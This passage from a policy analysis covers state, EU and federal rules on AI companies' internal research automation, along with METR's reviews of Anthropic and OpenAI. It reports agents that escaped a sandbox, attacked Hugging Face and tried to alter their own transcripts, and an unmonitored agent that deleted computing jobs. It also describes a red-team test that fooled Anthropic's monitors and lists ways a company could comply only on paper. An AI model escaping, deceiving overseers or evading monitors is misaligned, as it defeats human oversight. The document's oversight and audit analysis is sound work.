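| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
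| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require a company to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The operations in the second row are the calculations a computer performs during training. Both states count later stages such as reinforcement learning, so a company cannot avoid the law by moving work out of pretraining. But if a company learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, that model might fall below the threshold. This matters because more efficient training is one of the main expected results of automated research. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to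 update the definitions.

### What companies owe the public and what they owe officials

A framework under either state law must describe the company's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased weights and response to incidents. It must also describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively internally. California's law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these matters. New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which might make vague answers harder to defend.

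When a company deploys a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outsiders played in them. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a company that uses its best research agent only internally does not have to publish a report on it, even if the agent builds much of the next model.

State officials learn somewhat more, because a large developer must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. In California the company can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the state must agree to it. Neither law specifies what the assessment must measure or mentions AI research automation. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident in which a model helps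 make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades control. A company whose research had tripled in speed would therefore have to discuss the increase only if it thought the increase made one of those events more likely.

The summaries are exempt from public records laws in both states. New York can share them with other government bodies, but California's sharing clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials compare what a company tells different states, but it would not inform the public.

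New York is also adding more ways to enforce its law. Its registration portal opened on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers must register by January 1. Companies that develop or operate a frontier model in the state without registering can be penalized $1,000 a day. The state attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) describes a new research centre that will help the state examine companies' frameworks. The office in charge can also write new reporting rules, so it could ask for more information about research automation without new legislation.

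The US fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. Bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit probably matter more than the fines. The EU's limit is much higher, at 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with turnover of €20 billion.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two and finds that all three share the same main elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

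### Would state law have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

IFP writes that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. New York's law was not in force at the time, but its four-part definition of a "critical safety incident" is worded the same as California's.

Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, apply only if someone is killed or injured. Nothing suggests that the break-in hurt anybody.

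Another part covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The break-in was the right kind of event, since both laws list unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. But it was far too small to qualify, as no report puts the damage near $1 billion.

IFP's claim is weakest on the remaining part, which covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI. The law makes an exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed the test the agents were taking to elicit hacking, not to see whether they would falsify records.

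The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that meddling with some transcripts falls well short of that. The attorney general could reply that the agents had escaped, attacked another company and tried to hide the evidence. IFP is probably right about how a company would read the law in its own case, but the text does not clearly excuse OpenAI, and either side might win.

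California also requires OpenAI to follow its own legal framework, which lists sandboxes with restricted outbound connections among its protections. The case that OpenAI breached this duty is weaker, because it did have a sandbox, although the agents broke out of it.

Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would only have had to report it confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The accident on Anthropic's sensitive cluster, where an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, more clearly falls outside the definition because there was no injury and no sign of deception.

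### Employees who report problems

Because so much of the evidence is inside the companies, employees need to be able to report it safely. SB 53 bans retaliation against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

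A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes someone who monitors agents, but it may not include an engineer who notices that an agent has sabotaged a data filter. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of the act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

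Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid companies from punishing staff who raise concerns about violations. In its own policy, Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation, lets them report anonymously to someone other than the official who runs the policy, and rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people raising safety concerns. The policy also covers staff outside SB 53's definition, but Anthropic can change it.

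### Does EU law reach research?

The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code is much more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices, signatories must decide whether to proceed with *development*, release and use based on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. Neither state law makes development depend on the level of risk, though New York requires a large developer to register before it develops a frontier model there. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has sections on giving risk management enough resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

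European officials see more than the public does. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller document. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the risk report for each of its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

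The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that some lawyers think this puts the companies' security tests beyond the law's reach. That reading is natural for a model that never leaves the company, but less convincing for one that the company later sells in Europe, because the act requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although lawyers could dispute whether that includes a sealed test that reached the real internet.

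Under the Code, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. If that duty covers unreleased models, the Hugging Face break-in was much easier to classify as reportable in Europe than in California.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. The same article reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. A case about OpenAI's September escape might be simpler to bring than one about the July incidents, because the Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2.

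### Three bills in Congress

The United States had no federal statute setting general rules for private AI systems as of November 4, 張 reports. But members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Three of these bills bear directly on research inside AI companies, and IFP supports their disclosure rules.

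*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggests that the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. Developers would have to describe, in a public framework, how they review risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties are similar to New York's. Unless the bill defines an incident more broadly than the states do, it would leave the same doubt about whether a case like the break-in counts as one.

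The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, comes closest to addressing automated AI research. It would require reports on internal models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI "when unprompted". Research agents normally act on someone's instructions, so a strict reading might exclude the agents that do most of the automated research today.

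The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of the law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would matter most outside California.

None of the three looks close to passing. Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

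A federal law could also reduce public disclosure if it overrode state AI laws and its own reporting requirements were weak. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years, and reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

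### What can still stay secret

Suppose the company with the data filter is large enough for all these laws to apply, has an acceleration factor of 1.8, and keeps its best model for its own researchers. It must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not have to publish its acceleration factor, the share of research that its agents lead, how it divides its computing power, or how many of its agents' actions a monitor reads. It also does not have to disclose any delay in training its next model, or what its best model can do before releasing it. IFP wants companies to share many of these figures voluntarily and does not recommend a legal duty to publish them.

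Both states also let the company redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator might therefore be able to check a redaction later, but an ordinary reader has no way to challenge it.

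Suppose an agent weakens the filter in March, and staff find and repair the fault in May, before it has hurt anybody. If the agent made an honest mistake, the company has no incident to report under California's law. If the agent hid the change from its monitors, the company must judge whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decides so, it has 15 days to report the incident to the state. The public would see the case only as part of the state's anonymised annual summary, the first of which is due on January 1, 2027.

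## What independent reviewers have found

The laws let companies keep most of the evidence on research automation private, so the public relies on people who grade the published frameworks and on the few reviewers given access by a company. Much of those reviewers' published work on automated research is by METR and about Anthropic. METR has twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disputed how the company presented its case. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

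### Scores for the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

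| Part of risk management | Median score | Score for copying the best of the twelve on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies score close to zero on committing to look for dangers they have not already named, and none scores as high as 25% on stating how much risk it will accept. SaferAI also looked for safeguards against loss of control, the danger most closely tied to research agents, but companies mostly describe open research questions instead.

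SaferAI wants companies to state how much risk they will accept, giving both a probability and a severity. For example, the company with the data filter might accept at most a one in 10,000 chance a year that its agents cause a disaster of a stated size. It would then have to explain why catching 95 of 100 planted faults keeps the risk below that figure. If it promised only to keep the risk "acceptable", no outsider could prove it had broken that promise.

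The scores are low partly because the companies are measured against the standards of aviation and nuclear power, which had decades of accidents to learn from, while nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate the chance that an agent sabotages its successor. These difficulties don't explain the low scores on governance, where a company could reach 75% just by copying its competitors. Setting up internal audit and putting an executive in charge of risk don't require a scientific breakthrough, but seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic describes in detail anything like a risk executive.

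The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI gives credit for a promise to pause when safeguards fall short, so the rewrite would probably lower Anthropic's score.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six domains and, as Stelling and colleagues note, includes many safety practices outside the frameworks. SaferAI covers a narrower range so that it can read each framework more closely.

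A high mark for a framework is weak evidence of what the company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The company with the data filter could earn full marks for promising to plant a hundred faults before each training run, even if it never planted any. A company's practice can also be better than its framework. OpenAI's August monitoring rules go well beyond what its Preparedness Framework specifically requires for a model that is High in self-improvement.

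### Anthropic's case in February

Reviewers need a company's evidence to check its claims about its own models. METR received some of the evidence for Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic summarised much of its supporting evidence but did not publish it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this unpublished evidence included internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

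METR found the survey evidence inadequate and concluded that it provided little information about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's size, Anthropic's framing of it and the coarse answer options. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A survey like this can be inconclusive simply because the sample is small. If 15 people answer and none thinks the model could do a researcher's job, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with 18% of all staff thinking it could. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This would hardly matter in a survey of hundreds, but in a small one, the person who left the question blank may be the only one who had doubts about answering "no".

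METR's objection to the argument itself is more serious. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, as in the 18-day project described earlier.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but more evidence had come in since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The tests are a better reason than the lack of public reports, since a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it.

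METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also published two versions of its review. The first covers the report as METR originally received it, and the second accounts for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR tells readers to use the first. Publishing both is good practice, because the second alone would not show readers how weak the original case was.

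### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic addressed acceleration directly in its next report, in August. It publicly claimed that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

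Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, which would be precise for this kind of measurement, there would be a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic suspected that the estimate was too high, but lowering it to 1.8 with the same standard error would still leave a 25% chance. The public wording was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it omitted that Anthropic thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which is hard to dispute.

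In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". This phrase seems to mean the threshold for automated research, since Anthropic's policy has no lower one. The two judgements are compatible because models are supposed to reach a threshold before they become dangerous.

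Anthropic had changed that threshold on July 8, a week before the date its assessment covers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new wording among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change, but it should expect some suspicion because it made the threshold harder to meet so soon before applying it to itself.

Anthropic's policy guarantees an external review only after a threshold is crossed, so the answer "not yet" meant that the company did not have to get one. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out at the time that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review but had not. METR reviewed the section anyway, as part of a much larger investigation that Anthropic had agreed to.

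### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

That investigation ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR is funded by donations.

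METR describes its access as unprecedented. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR received figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

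Some of the most useful records were the dates on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. The internal models released to staff since Mythos make it very hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue this.

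METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The table shows this alongside METR's other results and the estimates that Mowshowitz takes from two of Anthropic's recent system cards.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
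| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Haiku system card | About 1.7 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. A sceptic looking only at the benchmarks could therefore still argue that little has changed.

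The 1.4 figure fits poorly with the main estimate, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make comparisons with them misleading. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

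METR based its overall judgement on the index and other evidence, some of which it could not publish. Not everyone on the team agreed with the judgement, and it applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Progress on open-ended work could be slower.

The interviews help explain how a speed-up might come about. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were right, research might not speed up as much, because researchers still have to wait for results and their experiments may fail.

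### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Taken literally, this would mean that progress, now about 1.9 times the old rate, would be about 1.2 times that rate without AI. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

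AI still contributes mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, which is unfortunate because much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about bottlenecks.

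Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Companies use computing power for experiments as well as training. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli argues that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

A rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli also uses, shows how this could happen. Suppose AI doubles the work that researchers get done, and the company also doubles the computing power for experiments. Research output then doubles, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. AI alone would have multiplied output by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, producing 46% of the gain.

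But AI's share of the gain depends on which factor is counted first. If computing power is counted first, the extra computing power alone would have raised output by a factor of 1.37, leaving 63% of the gain to AI. If the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it worth having, AI should arguably be credited with the whole gain. Tadepalli's argument is a good reason not to rely on the 80% figure, but a much weaker reason to think that AI played a minor part.

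Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result to consider whether AI could plausibly have done this much. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment, did not see the redacted evidence and was writing in a personal capacity.

For overall progress to double while computing power for training keeps growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess is that doubling progress today would take 10 times as much labour.

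Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at judging their own speed and the polls weren't designed to measure it. Kwa's estimate from merged code was much lower, at about 2.5 times. With the same steps and invented split between computing power and methods as before, a 2.5-times gain in productivity gives an acceleration of only about 1.3 times, which is at the bottom of the range METR would find unsurprising. Kwa's figure used code from the second quarter, and Anthropic has had better models since, which may explain part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that AI either helps with much more than coding or contributes less to the acceleration than METR believes.

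### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra thinks Anthropic has met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic has moved some way toward that view since August. Cotra reports that the company told investors, in its filing to go public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing, so this statement deserves more weight than most.

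The argument that the threshold has not been crossed depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate in the past, while METR compared it with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period included a slow stretch and the fastest sustained rate was 15% above the average, a ratio of 1.9 between current and past progress would fall to about 1.65.

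It is therefore uncertain whether the rate Anthropic has *observed* meets the test. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic *expects*, and it is harder to argue that this part hasn't been met. The estimates have been rising, AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase, and METR sees nothing that would obviously stop it. Anthropic has also told investors that it may imminently meet the test, which is close to saying that it expects to. On the public evidence, Cotra's argument is stronger.

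### The evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public, but it could not remove METR's conclusions about risk or stop METR from disclosing that Anthropic had made redactions. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of forecasts. METR writes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

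Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

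That defence is partly convincing. If Anthropic published which of its training methods had improved most, its rivals would copy them, and AI progress would speed up further. It is less clear why this would justify withholding every number. The public could learn a good deal from a growth rate for training efficiency, and competitors would learn much less from it without the methods behind it.

The redacted evidence may not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may well be true, since METR became more confident than the index alone would justify.

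METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives no reason. Knowing the split would have helped show whether safety research is getting a fair share of the speedup.

### How Anthropic chooses its reviewers

Under the April version of its policy, Anthropic picks its own reviewers, in consultation with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers must have significant experience testing models for dangerous abilities and must understand how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is in training. Their incentives should also favour candour. Anthropic rules out a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it.

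Under the conflict-of-interest rules, neither the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review, nor anyone above them may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also may not have a relative, partner or housemate there. In their published comments, reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where they disagree, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They must keep confidential details secret but may otherwise criticise Anthropic, including its conduct during the review.

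METR fits these rules fairly well, though it helped with Anthropic's first policy in 2023. During the assessment, METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The April rules don't mention job offers explicitly, though such offers are an obvious risk in a field where a few companies hire many of the specialists. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic's data to do this kind of work, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

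The terms of outside review have improved within a few months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they saw only the internal version of the Risk Report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something.

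Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More reviewers would help, because independent review currently relies mostly on one organisation's judgement. If METR has misread the hidden evidence, nobody else outside Anthropic is well placed to notice.

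### Tests of the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has also tested safeguards directly. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because a model has to think through an attack and monitors can often read its reasoning. If monitors had read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. The argument holds as long as agents plan in readable text and the monitors read all of it. By the August report, Anthropic's monitors were reading all extended reasoning in its most common agent software, but they covered much less elsewhere. An agent that could plan without writing anything down, or that ran in a poorly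 monitored part of the company, would be closer to the position of the researcher, whose planning the monitors did not see.

OpenAI has allowed a similar exercise. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents, as it stood up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. The exercise also does not show how well the monitoring system OpenAI described in August works.

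### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models more often than its claims about research automation. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. But the system card for GPT-5.5 reported no outside test of self-improvement, as the May critique pointed out.

Testing a model before release is useful, but it answers a narrower question than the one METR asked at Anthropic. A tester can find out how long a task the model can complete, but would need OpenAI's records of unreleased models, computing power and staff to tell whether the model has sped up the company's research. This limit matters more now that OpenAI has judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be High, because one of the two tests for Critical is the speed of OpenAI's own progress.

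The lack of an outside check at the High threshold did little harm, because OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed it even though that was inconvenient for the company. OpenAI would have to halt development if a model crossed the Critical threshold, so it would have a much stronger incentive to conclude that the model had not.

Even less is public about Google DeepMind. METR lists it as one of five partners in its pilot risk assessments, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. METR planned to combine the results into a judgement about the industry, which would not reveal whether any one company had crossed its own threshold. No outsider has published an estimate of how much AI has sped up Google DeepMind's research.

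## How outsiders could verify that promised measures are in place

Suppose the company with the data filter announces that it monitors all its research agents. Its managers could believe this and still be wrong, because some agents may be running where the monitoring team didn't think to look. To check the claim, an outsider needs access to records that the company keeps for its own purposes and the freedom to choose which ones to read, but few outsiders have either.

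A promise also has to be specific enough that outsiders could show it to be false. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its overseers. Cotra would rather have investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do. This is a good objection to "verifying" a claim that catastrophic risk is low, but it applies less to claims about a company's daily practices, since an agent session either has a monitoring record or lacks one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which outsiders try to confirm or refute specific safety claims.

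### Six measures and the records they leave

The table covers six measures that the companies have promised or say they already use.

| Measure | Records it leaves | Who could inspect them | How to comply only on paper | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitor all use of Astra with tools | Agent transcripts, monitor results, alerts | An evaluator working inside the company | Leave out agents that staff start outside the usual software | Compare monitoring records with computing bills, and plant misbehaving agents |
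| Anthropic: review infrastructure code automatically before merging | Code history, review results, overrides | An evaluator who can read the code | Classify risky changes as something other than infrastructure | Submit faulty changes unannounced and count how many the review catches |
| OpenAI: apply listed security controls at High | Access lists, login records, audit reports | A security firm or a government agency | Protect the main copy of the weights but not copies on research machines | Search for other copies, and hire a team to try to steal a decoy |
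| Anthropic: wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Internal release dates, records of which teams used which model | An evaluator with usage records | Label the work as safety research, or use a nearly identical earlier version | Examine every large job that used any version of the model in those 14 days |
| Google DeepMind: write a safety case before high-risk internal use at a critical level | Dated drafts, reviewers' comments, approval, date of first use | An evaluator or a board committee | Decide first, then collect favourable evidence | Let the evaluator choose some of the tests and see all the failures |
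| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Training schedules, chip and electricity use | Government staff, or an evaluator with data-centre records | Stop the named run and continue it under another name | Account for all of the company's large computing jobs |

In most of the stronger checks, an auditor either plants a fault to see whether anyone catches it or compares two sets of records that different people keep for different purposes. For example, if an auditor compares monitoring records with computing bills, a company that wanted to exaggerate its monitoring would also have to alter the bills, which its finance staff and suppliers read.

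The 14-day wait is partly easy to check because there are records of when Anthropic released models to its staff, and METR has already used those dates. Deciding what counts as capabilities research is harder, since work such as repairing training environments can serve both safety and capabilities.

### How many agent sessions an auditor must check

As an example of the first row, the company with the data filter runs 50,000 agent sessions in a week and says that its monitor covers all of them, but the monitor misses 2%, or 1,000 sessions. An auditor picks sessions at random and checks whether the monitor received each one in full.

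Each session has a 0.98 chance of being covered, so the chance that *n* sessions are all covered, and the auditor notices nothing, is 0.98^*n*. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

which means 149 sessions. For 99% confidence the number is 228. The total hardly matters, so a company with ten times as many sessions would need almost the same sample. At half an hour for each session, one person could check 149 in about two working weeks.

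If the auditor finds no gap in 149 sessions, they can be 95% confident that the gap is smaller than 2%, but the company still cannot claim full coverage. It would take about 3,000 sessions to rule out a gap of 0.1%, or to measure a 2% gap to within half a percentage point. If the company let the auditor run the software, it could match all 50,000 sessions against the monitor's records in minutes. The auditor would then use sampling for the slower work of opening sessions to check that the matches are real.

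Gaps are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose all 1,000 missing sessions ran on one sensitive cluster, which handles 2,000 sessions a week. The gap would be 2% of the company's sessions but 50% of that cluster's. A random sample of 149 would include only about six sessions from that cluster. An auditor who sampled each cluster separately would need only five sessions from this one for a 97% chance of finding the gap, and would also learn that it was on a sensitive cluster.

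These checks depend on a complete list of sessions. If the company draws up the list from its monitoring system, the list will omit the 1,000 sessions that the system missed, and an auditor could check the other 49,000 and find no faults. On Anthropic's sensitive cluster, the unmonitored agents were ones that another agent had started. The auditor therefore needs a second list, perhaps from the software that assigns jobs to chips. If that software shows a million chip-hours of agent work and the monitored sessions account for 980,000, the company has to explain the other 20,000 chip-hours.

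The agents must not be able to edit either list. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their logging tools as critical to security, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

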